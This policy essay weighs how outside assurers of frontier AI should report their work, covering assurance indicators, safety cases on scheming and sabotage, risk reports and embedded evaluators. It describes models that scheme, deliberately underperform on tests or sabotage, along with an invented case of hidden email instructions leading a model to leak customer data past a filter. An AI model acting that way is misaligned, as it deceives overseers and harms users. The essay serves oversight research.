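A second assurer can check the first by repeating its examination with equivalent access, which is called *re-performance*. Brundage and colleagues suggest it as a method for inspectors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, already has a criterion for third-party replication. Anthropic's policy scored 50% on it because it committed the company to publishing material from its evaluations but didn't require anyone to replicate them. The criterion gives credit for promises, whereas an indicator should count the re-performances that took place and how often the second assurer agreed with the first.

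The table lists 17 candidate indicators. Nine have a source that proposes the measure or requests the underlying information. Two cover a subject raised in a source but use a new formula. The remaining six, marked "new", adapt ideas from financial auditing and security testing, and nobody appears to have proposed them for frontier AI.

| Indicator and definition | What it tells a reader | Who holds the data | How someone could game it | Source |
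| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Independence** | | | | |
| Fee dependence: fees from the developer ÷ assurer's total revenue, past 12 months | What the assurer would lose with the client | Assurer | Pay through grants, computing credits or an affiliate | Brundage and colleagues |
| Selection: who chose the assurer, and from how many candidates | Whether the developer could shop for a lenient assurer | Developer | Let a board or regulator choose from a hand-picked shortlist | New |
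| Publication control: who can approve, redact or block the report | Whether bad news could reach the reader | Both | Grant the right to publish but threaten future access | *Evaluation Cards*; *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |
| **Competence** | | | | |
| Relevant expertise: person-days by staff with stated experience in the risk ÷ all person-days | Whether specialists did the work | Assurer | Define "experience" loosely | Desai; formula new |
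| **Access** | | | | |
| Access level: AL1 to AL3, graded separately for model, information and time | What the assurer could have found | Both | Grant deep access but restrict the number of requests | Charnock and colleagues |
| Requests granted: requests met in full and on time ÷ requests made | Whether the developer obstructed the work | Both | Ask only for what the developer will grant | New |
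| **Effort** | | | | |
| Person-days: people × days worked | How much work stands behind the conclusion | Assurer | Fill the hours with junior staff or routine tests | New |
| Time before release: business days of access before launch | Whether there was time to adapt and repeat tests | Both | Open access early but supply a working model late | Charnock and colleagues |
| **Coverage** | | | | |
| Claims examined ÷ safety claims made | How much of the developer's case the assurer checked | Both | Split easy claims into several, or make fewer claims | New |
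| Internal models: included or not | Whether models used only inside the company escaped scrutiny | Developer | Include one harmless internal model | Brundage and colleagues |
| **Findings** | | | | |
| Number of findings, by severity | What the assurer found, and how serious it was | Assurer | Merge findings or downgrade them | Desai; grading new |
| Time to fix: median days from report to a fix the assurer has checked, plus the number still open | Whether the developer acted on the findings | Both | Close a finding with a superficial fix | New |
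| Omissions: number of redactions and unreported tests, with reasons | How much the reader can't see | Both | Call a failed test a "trial run" | *Evaluation Cards*; *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |
| **Currency** | | | | |
| Version match: differences between the tested and deployed versions | Whether the result applies to the product on sale | Developer | Keep the model's name but change its filters or tools | *Evaluation Cards*; Brundage and colleagues |
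| **Checks on the assurer** | | | | |
| Re-performance: matching conclusions ÷ examinations repeated | Whether another assurer would agree | Second assurer | Repeat only the easy examinations | Brundage and colleagues |
| Inspection: date and result of the last outside inspection | Whether someone competent has reviewed the assurer's work | Oversight body | Prepare a few model files for inspectors | Brundage and colleagues |
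| Later incidents: incidents within the scope of a favourable conclusion, next 12 months | Whether events contradicted the assurer | Developer | Draw the scope narrowly, or don't report incidents | New |

Several of these indicators only make sense alongside others. Ten findings might mean that the developer was careless or that the assurer was thorough, and person-days and coverage help to tell the two apart. A later incident doesn't prove that the assurer did bad work, since an assurer that takes on risky developers will see more incidents. An assurer that signs five reports a year may also go years without an incident by luck.

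Some indicators also conflict. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a lot during the last 20 business days before its release. An assurer who starts early scores well on time but badly on how closely the tested version matches the released one.

Re-performance could lead two careful assurers to different conclusions about a complex system. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many sources of variance to the result. Readers could tell from a low match rate that they shouldn't rely heavily on either conclusion, but not which assurer was at fault.

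The developer or the assurer holds most of the data, and both benefit from looking good. Version match is easier for others to check. Brundage and colleagues mention a tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its API. An inspector would probably have to verify fee dependence and person-days, because checking them requires access to the assurer's accounts and timesheets.

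### Two assurers with the same conclusion

Take two invented developers with similar models, each of which has published ten safety claims. Alder examines the first developer and Birch examines the second. Both assurers report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error in the developer's claims. An insurer deciding what to charge each developer sees two identical sentences. With indicators, it would see this:

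| Indicator | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee dependence | £300,000 ÷ £500,000 = 60% | £1.2 million ÷ £15 million = 8% |
| Publication control | Developer must approve | Developer can redact, with each redaction marked |
| Model access | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Requests granted | 4 of 4 (100%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Person-days | 3 people × 5 days = 15 | 8 people × 30 days = 240 |
| Time before release | 5 business days | 30 business days |
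| Claims examined | 2 of 10 (20%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Findings | None | 6, of which 2 serious; all fixed, in a median of 9 days |
| Version match | Tested the released version | Tested an earlier version, then repeated a fifth of the tests on the released one |

Birch did 16 times as much work as Alder and examined more than three times as many claims, spending about 34 person-days per claim compared with Alder's 7.5. The insurer has good reason to give Birch's conclusion more weight.

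Alder nevertheless looks better on three rows. Its developer granted every request, but Alder made only four. It had no findings, probably because it investigated very little. These two rows would mislead an insurer that read them alone, and an average of all the percentages would hide the problem. The raw counts, "4 of 4" and "18 of 24", are more informative than 100% and 75%.

Alder's third advantage is real, because it tested the product that customers can buy, but how much that helps depends on the number of tests. Suppose Alder made 100 attempts to get round the safeguards, while Birch made 3,000 on the earlier version after the fixes and repeated 600 on the released version. Suppose also that a last-minute change to each model introduced a weakness that one in 1,000 attempts would exploit. Alder would have about a 90% chance of missing it, and Birch about 55%. Birch is still ahead,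 but by much less than a reader would expect from its 3,000 attempts.

None of these rows shows whether Birch's eight people were good at attacking a model. The indicator for relevant expertise would help a little, though experience is an imperfect guide to skill. Testing would be needed to find out whether such indicators track the quality of the work at all.

### Applying the set to Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra

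Apollo's entry in the GPT-6 Astra system card was the only one of the five with a figure for time. Its details on access, tests and results answer the 17 indicators as follows:

| Indicator | Apollo's tests of Astra |
| --- | --- |
| Fee dependence | Blank |
| Selection | Blank |
| Publication control | Blank |
| Relevant expertise | Blank |
| Access level | Partial: chain of thought visible for two of the three days |
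| Requests granted | Blank |
| Person-days | Blank: three days, but no team size |
| Time before release | Three days |
| Claims examined | Blank: no developer's claim to check |
| Internal models | Blank |
| Findings | Partial: rates of misbehaviour, such as 17 in 10,000 runs, without a grade for severity |
| Time to fix | Blank |
| Omissions | Blank |
| Version match | Partial: "near-final", without a list of differences |
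| Re-performance | Blank |
| Inspection | Blank |
| Later incidents | Blank |

That makes one complete answer, three partial answers and 13 blanks. A blank means only that the answer isn't in these details. It isn't evidence of concealment, and OpenAI or Apollo may have given some of the facts elsewhere.

Four of the blanks are not the fault of either organisation. Apollo ran an evaluation, so it had no set of claims to work through. Re-performance needs a second assurer, and inspection needs an oversight body, which Brundage and colleagues were still calling for in January 2026. OpenAI released Astra only in September, so there has been little time for later incidents to happen.

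OpenAI or Apollo could answer each of the other nine in a line or two. Answers about internal models or unfixed problems might help a competitor or an attacker. Most of the rest concern the assurer's contract, staffing and dealings with the developer.

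## The case for publishing the argument and its limits

If OpenAI and Apollo filled in every blank in the table above, an insurer would know how long Apollo tested Astra, with what access and for what fee, but not why those tests should lead anyone to think Astra is safe enough to sell. Publishing a single conclusion would leave out that reasoning too. Supporters of publishing the argument want developers to make it public, including its weak points, so that outsiders can see what the conclusion depends on.

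*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case is one way to do this. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aerospace and car making later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

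### How a safety case works

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The table shows the main parts of a safety case and how DeepMind filled them in.

| Part | Purpose | DeepMind's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim | What the developer wants readers to accept | Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally |
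| Sub-claims | Smaller claims that together imply the top claim | (1) To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. (2) Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these |
| Evidence | Reasons to believe each sub-claim | For (1), published research and an analysis of threats. For (2), tests on tasks that stand in for real sabotage |
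| Assumptions | What must hold for the evidence to count | Staff oversee the model about as well as they oversee people, and the model didn't deliberately underperform in the tests |
| Known doubts, or *defeaters* | Reasons the argument might fail | DeepMind listed several, some of them about human oversight, but expected the case to hold for the near future |

The argument's structure shows which evidence matters most. If scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. DeepMind offered evidence that it lacks both, so a flaw in one set of tests wouldn't invalidate the conclusion. But if a model could do severe harm without exceptional stealth, the stealth tests would no longer matter, and the conclusion would depend entirely on the situational awareness tests. A reader who saw only the conclusion and the number of days spent on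 testing couldn't notice this.

### What an outside reviewer adds

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) critically reviewed the published case. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They set out to show that the system was not safe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports their case.

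The reviewers concentrated on the first sub-claim, which DeepMind had supported partly by asserting that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In response, they cited two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to a privileged system and a failure of the usual checks, and nobody had to hide anything.

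CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers had to choose because DeepMind's paper didn't define the term. The paper also didn't specify what "internal deployment" covered at a company with about 185,000 employees, or when the case would expire. The last omission matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking.

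On the second sub-claim, the reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so they may have missed answers to some of these criticisms in its internal documents. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Their review came out in April 2026, ten months after DeepMind published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, too late for a customer deciding whether to adopt the model at launch.

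A reviewer can work faster when the developer cooperates. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR published its assessment about a month later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the report and other materials. METR summarised Anthropic's argument, assessed the evidence and reasoning, and discussed the redactions in the public version, so outsiders could read an assessment by a reviewer that had seen the redacted passages.

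### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, support safety cases for AI but think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. Most AI safety cases justify releasing a model that the developer has already built, largely by arguing that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. Aerospace engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the design decisions made throughout its development as well as by its test results. For a frontier model, such decisions might include which dangerous material to filter out of the training data, or whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

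Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that supports a claim of no risk from new kinds of cyberattack with evidence, but without an argument for why that evidence is enough. This is a serious omission for external users. System cards already give them plenty of test results, and a safety case is useful mainly because it connects those results to a conclusion.

AI researchers often cite the record of safety cases in dangerous industries to justify using them for AI. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. They want developers to list hazards before building a model and keep the list up to date until they retire the model. For each hazard, the developer would first try to eliminate it, then make it less likely or less severe, and finally record the remaining risk and who accepted it. For example, a developer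 can't remove all knowledge relevant to biological weapons from its training data, so it might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

This would make a published argument more informative, because readers would learn what the developer did as well as what its testers failed to find. But Feakins and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram of two hazards, built from existing research, rather than a complete case for a real model. They also expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. A developer could therefore document its hazards thoroughly and still have to guess how much each safeguard reduced the risk.

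### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed key dangers and that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues cite the review for the term "paper safety", meaning a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. A year before the review, the safety engineer Tim Kelly had complained about safety cases that became "shelf-ware".

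Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry about AI in 2025, arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should publish risk reports instead. A safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, while a risk report can end with an uncomfortable estimate, although a developer could still write one carelessly. Anthropic has published risk reports of this kind. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic put the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low but not negligible".

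A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this may no longer hold, because developers are in a hurry and can use AI to write documents that sound coherent. They want the person who approves a release to show that they can explain the argument, reason and predict with it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand and whether it matters. The team has designed tests for this but hasn't yet tried them. An insurer would probably learn more from an honest list of these gaps than from another chapter of the safety case.

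### Scope statements

Few readers have time for a full safety case, but they could get part of the benefit from a few lines about what the assurer examined. Security certificates already come with such a scope statement. Readers often assume a certificate covers more than it does, or stays true for longer. Verizon, which investigates thefts of payment-card data, reported in 2018 that none of the breached organisations it had examined since 2010 fully complied with the card industry's security standard at the time of the breach. An organisation can pass its assessment and then let its controls lapse, or suffer a breach in a system the assessor never examined.

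One proposal from the security field would require every assurance report on AI to state in plain language what the assurer checked, when, with what access, and what readers may not conclude. The last item is the most useful because it addresses the mistake readers are likely to make. For example, a bank that connects a model to its customers' email has built a system that didn't exist when the developer's assurers did their work. The report could include a sentence warning the bank that the results don't cover systems the developer's customers build on the model.

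In a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR states that both Anthropic's report and the review cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview. A customer choosing between those models needs that information at the top of the first page. Even a prominent scope statement shows only what the work covers, so readers still need the argument to judge whether the work supports the conclusion.

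### Validity conditions

A *validity condition* is an assumption that must keep holding for the assurer's conclusion to remain usable, whereas a scope statement describes what the assurer examined. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to specify its validity conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and to state which changes would require a new examination. After such a change, the certification would lose its status or drop to a lower level until the assurer had reviewed the change.

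Some checks would happen more often than others. Assurers might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, examine a new model at release, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily, such as how the model responds through its API. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker that would show each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions, updated as the facts change.

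METR already does a small part of this by hand. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the company's Opus 4.6 report, and promised an updated review if the revision materially affected METR's opinions (METR, 2026). Deciding what counts as a material change is harder, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold. If every small update cancels a conclusion, customers will soon ignore the cancellations, but a loose threshold would let the system change substantially while the conclusion stayed in force.

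Customers also can't see most of the relevant changes. A condition such as "valid while the output filter is unchanged" is little use to a bank unless someone monitors the filter and tells the bank when it changes. The published condition should therefore name who is responsible for checking it and where they will announce a withdrawal.

### What a compliance review can disclose

Many developers have written safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own framework. This is a narrower question than whether the system is safe. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in May 2025, of which Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews. They set out four options for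 what a company could disclose afterwards:

| Disclosure | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | The review gives outsiders no assurance |
| A statement that the review took place, possibly with the overall result | That someone looked, and perhaps whether the company passed | The company has little outside pressure to fix problems |
| A summary report | The main findings | Readers may suspect that the company left out bad news |
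| A detailed report with planned follow-up, redacted where necessary | How the reviewer worked, what they found and what the company will do | Companies may resist, and internal approval can be slow |

Homewood and colleagues also group these options into packages. A company taking the minimalist approach would only acknowledge the review. A more ambitious company would publish the overall result and share a summary privately with business customers, industry bodies and government, so the bank would see some of the reasoning but individual users would see only the verdict. A company taking the comprehensive approach would publish the summary and share the detailed report only privately.

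Compliance is also easy to overrate, because a company that promises little can keep all its promises. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the company can't break. They suggest turning vague commitments into specific checks. In their hypothetical example, a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release. The reviewer checks five things, including whether two employees are assigned to monitor the case and whether the company reviews its list of threats every quarter. If the company published those results, the bank would know whether anyone was monitoring the validity conditions.

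### A published summary for an invented model

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a standard summary of an audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. The auditor would confirm that any summary the company publishes is fair. The draft below also includes the reasoning, which they would leave in the full report, and combines the main parts of a safety case with a scope statement and validity conditions. In this invented example, businesses use a model called Heron 2 to read and answer email, and an assurer called Cedar did the examination.

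| Heron 2: hidden instructions in email | |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions will make Heron 2 send customer data to an outsider. |
| Argument | Heron 2 ignores most hidden instructions. If it obeys one, a separate filter blocks any email to an address the business hasn't approved. |
| Evidence | Cedar sent 3,000 attack emails. Heron 2 obeyed 24, and the filter blocked all 24. |
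| Assumptions | The business keeps the filter on, and attackers can't add approved addresses. |
| Known doubts | The filter had to act only 24 times. Cedar's testers didn't know how it worked, but a real attacker might. |
| Scope | Version 2.1 with safeguards on, tested for 25 business days through the API, in English only. |
| Do not conclude | That Heron 2 is safe with attachments, other tools or other languages. |
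| Valid until | March 31, 2027, or until the developer changes the model or the filter, or someone reports a successful attack. Cedar monitors these conditions and posts any withdrawal on its website. |
| Withheld | The attack emails and the filter's rules, which could help attackers. Cedar has seen both. |
| Conclusion | Nothing in Cedar's work suggests that the claim is wrong (limited assurance, AAL-1). Cedar wrote this summary, and the developer corrected two facts. |

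The entry on withheld material follows a recommendation in the review of DeepMind's safety case. When a developer has to keep evidence confidential, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

With this summary, the bank can work out how its own plans affect the risk. Cedar's 3,000 attempts without a successful attack support the claim for the setup it tested. But if the bank wants its agent to reply to anyone who writes in, it would have to turn the filter off, and on Cedar's figures about 1 attack in 125 would then succeed (24 ÷ 3,000). The bank could not have learned this from the conclusion alone or from the number of person-days.

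Publishing the known doubts also helps. If attackers learned to fool Heron 2 every time, the bank would depend entirely on the filter. Cedar's evidence for the filter is fairly weak, because a filter that missed one attack in ten would still have had about an 8% chance of blocking all 24 attacks (0.9^24).

### Who would read it

The main objection is that few external users can follow an argument like this. Even reviewers with strong technical backgrounds needed months to work through DeepMind's case. The Heron summary is much easier to follow, but a parent choosing a chatbot for a child won't consider how often a filter had to act. An elaborate argument may even reassure people who haven't understood it.

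Supporters can reply that others will read the argument on the public's behalf, as researchers already do. In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR objected that the argument misses the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Most people could understand that objection, though few would have come up with it themselves. After Anthropic's first sabotage report, a reader posted *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* on the forum LessWrong. The post described the report as the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case for a model".

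Journalists are less dependable. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* opens with three AI-generated bullet points, which the newsroom reviewed. All three concern risky behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 in tests, and none mentions Anthropic's argument about the overall risk.

Insurers have the strongest financial reason to read carefully, since they would pay for a mistake. We can still only guess whether they would hire people who can assess a safety case. Some business customers already employ such people. In their later paper, Barrett and colleagues discuss a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The company needs a safety argument for its own product, and could build on one from the AI developer. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently supply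 safety cases for this purpose.

The reply therefore works best for researchers and businesses with safety engineers, who can do little unless developers publish. But publishing exposes a developer to criticism that its more secretive rivals avoid. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worried that its criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. It also described the gaps it found as typical of the field.

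## The case for limited public disclosure

A published list of the faults in a safety argument may help people who want to misuse the model. Supporters of limited disclosure would therefore send the details in confidence to people who can act on them, such as the developer's board, a regulator or the body that accredits the assurer. The public would learn that a qualified assurer did the work, and perhaps whether the developer passed. Air passengers already accept a similar arrangement, in which a regulator reads an aircraft's certification file on their behalf.

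Nobody seems to have defended limited public disclosure at length for frontier AI. Some of the reasons for it come from developers and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Others come from fields such as auditing and aviation. The closest thing to a shared industry position is the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), a technical report on how developers work with outside assessors. The Forum takes no explicit position in the report on what the public should see.

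### Reasons for confidentiality

The details of an assessment can help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the documents reviewers receive must balance completeness with security, especially for safeguards, "where detailed information could enable exploitation". It would give even vetted assessors "only the minimum information necessary". According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic does not publish everything because malicious actors could use some of the information.

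Security is a strong reason to withhold attack methods and unfixed weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to withhold the scope of an assurer's work. If an assurer discovers that a filter misses dangerous requests split across several messages, publishing the finding before the developer fixes the filter would show attackers how to get past it. A scope statement could also help attackers. The invented Heron 2 summary discloses that Cedar tested only in English, which might prompt an attacker to try Welsh. However, an attacker can try Welsh in a few minutes without the summary, while a bank with Welsh-speaking customers has no other way to learn that Cedar didn't test in Welsh.

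Developers often also want to protect trade secrets. In comments to NTIA, Anthropic (2023) asked for a confidential registry where developers would report large training runs to their government, and for auditors who could protect valuable intellectual property. Keeping trade secrets protects the company more than the public, and the same information may be relevant to a model's risk, so developers and assurers can disagree in good faith about what to remove before publication.

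People may also speak more freely in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum observes that reviews of a developer's whole safety argument work best when reviewers and developers exchange feedback repeatedly. An engineer is more likely to admit a doubt in such a conversation if the doubt won't be published. Pilots and others in US aviation have reported mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database, so the industry still learns from them.

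Staff at AI companies may have more to fear from their employer than from the public. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks this could discourage others from talking to assessors. Encouraging candour is therefore a good reason to keep staff anonymous, but a poor one for withholding the assurer's conclusions.

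Measures also tend to become less useful once people are rewarded for improving them, which economists call Goodhart's law. If insurers gave discounts for person-days, assurers could add junior staff until the figure looked good. An overseer that keeps its measures private can change them without warning, or ignore them and examine the work itself. No developer or industry body appears to have used this argument against publishing AI assurance indicators. Brundage and colleagues also worry about gaming, but they want public assessments of auditors.

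The last reason is that the field is too young for fair comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that, without technical standards, their results are hard to compare. Frontier models' outputs also vary from run to run, so even a careful repeat of an assessment may give a different result.

Small numbers make this worse. Suppose ten equally good assurers each sign five favourable conclusions a year, and each conclusion has a 4% chance of an incident within its scope in the following year. About eight of the ten would have a clean record (0.96^5 = 82%), and the other two would look careless. An assurer whose conclusions were twice as likely to precede an incident would still have a clean record about two times in three (0.92^5 = 66%). Publishing these records after one year would mostly reward luck. This problem affects measures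 of outcomes, but an assurer's fee income doesn't vary by chance in the same way, and reporting it doesn't require a large sample.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

If the public can't see how good the safety assurance was, someone else has to check it. In financial auditing, a public overseer decides who may audit, inspects auditors' work and punishes them if it is bad. In the US, this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. Until then, American audit firms had largely reviewed one another.

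A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. They mainly check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion, and don't repeat the whole audit. They also examine the firm's quality control, for example how it supervises staff and protects its independence. The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individuals from such audits or revoke the firm's registration.

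The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes failings in particular audits, without naming the audited companies. Criticisms of the firm's quality control go in a separate part, which stays confidential for at least 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction in that time, this part never becomes public. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish it. This gives the firm a reason to fix its problems quickly, and its clients don't hear about those it has fixed.

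When an audit firm doesn't fix the problems that the PCAOB criticizes confidentially, the public can wait years to see the criticisms. The PCAOB issued an inspection report on Deloitte in May 2008 but didn't publish the confidential criticisms until October 2011. Secrecy also doesn't prevent gaming. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect.

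The PCAOB has relied on inspection for most of its history. It adopted a rule on published metrics in 2024 and withdrew it within months.

### An equivalent for AI

Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposed overseer of AI auditors on the PCAOB. But they would also give the public a standard summary of every audit, so their proposal does not support the PCAOB's secrecy.

An inspector also needs a standard to inspect against. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing audit standards once isn't enough, and may do harm by adding more inconsistent standards that nobody follows. It proposes a permanent board, like those in other safety-critical industries, to develop audit methods and update them as AI changes. The board's standards would cover the whole development process as well as the finished system. The PCAOB both sets standards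 and inspects, but for AI, separate bodies could do these two jobs.

The Frontier Model Forum wants the field to develop accreditation, which would identify qualified assessors before they start work. It also wants standard ways to conduct and report assessments, but it doesn't propose an inspector with powers to punish.

In the earlier invented example, two assurers reached the same conclusion, Alder after 15 person-days and Birch after 240. Under limited disclosure, an insurer would see only that both held a licence. An inspector who opened Alder's files would find that it had examined two claims out of ten, and could stop Alder from signing another conclusion until it did more. The insurer would be safer, because both assurers would have to meet a minimum. But the insurer still couldn't tell that Birch did much more than the minimum, and Birch would have less reason to keep doing so.

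### Embedded evaluators

Since September 2026, developers have been testing an arrangement in which outsiders work inside the company and see much more than they can publish. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

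Evaluators' right to publish proved harder to agree on. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI principles that would give developers time to fix problems before findings are published and let them request redactions. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

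NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on October 15. OpenAI signed up its first four assessors a month later, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The post by thezvi gives Apollo Research's terms, and the fourth row of the table comes from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

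| Evaluator and developer | Access | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
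| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Its own report, subject to redactions, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

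METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than those for some earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR also takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a central part of Amodei's proposal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves assessment team members and chooses which employees they can speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but Transluce confirms that OpenAI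 must approve its embedded staff.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a true statement that only its employees can confirm.

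The Transluce pilot comes closest to what supporters of limited disclosure have in mind. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a redacted version to the public. However, it has also promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is roughly the "requests granted" indicator from the candidate set.

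Even employee-level access doesn't guarantee a thorough examination. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. If he is right, outsiders should want to know how much the team reviewed.

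### Trusting an overseer that doesn't exist

Under limited disclosure, customers and insurers have to rely on an overseer, and frontier AI doesn't have one. Embedded evaluators don't serve as that overseer, because they are assurers themselves and the developers choose them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners. Clubic reports that Anthropic accepts the comparison is imperfect.

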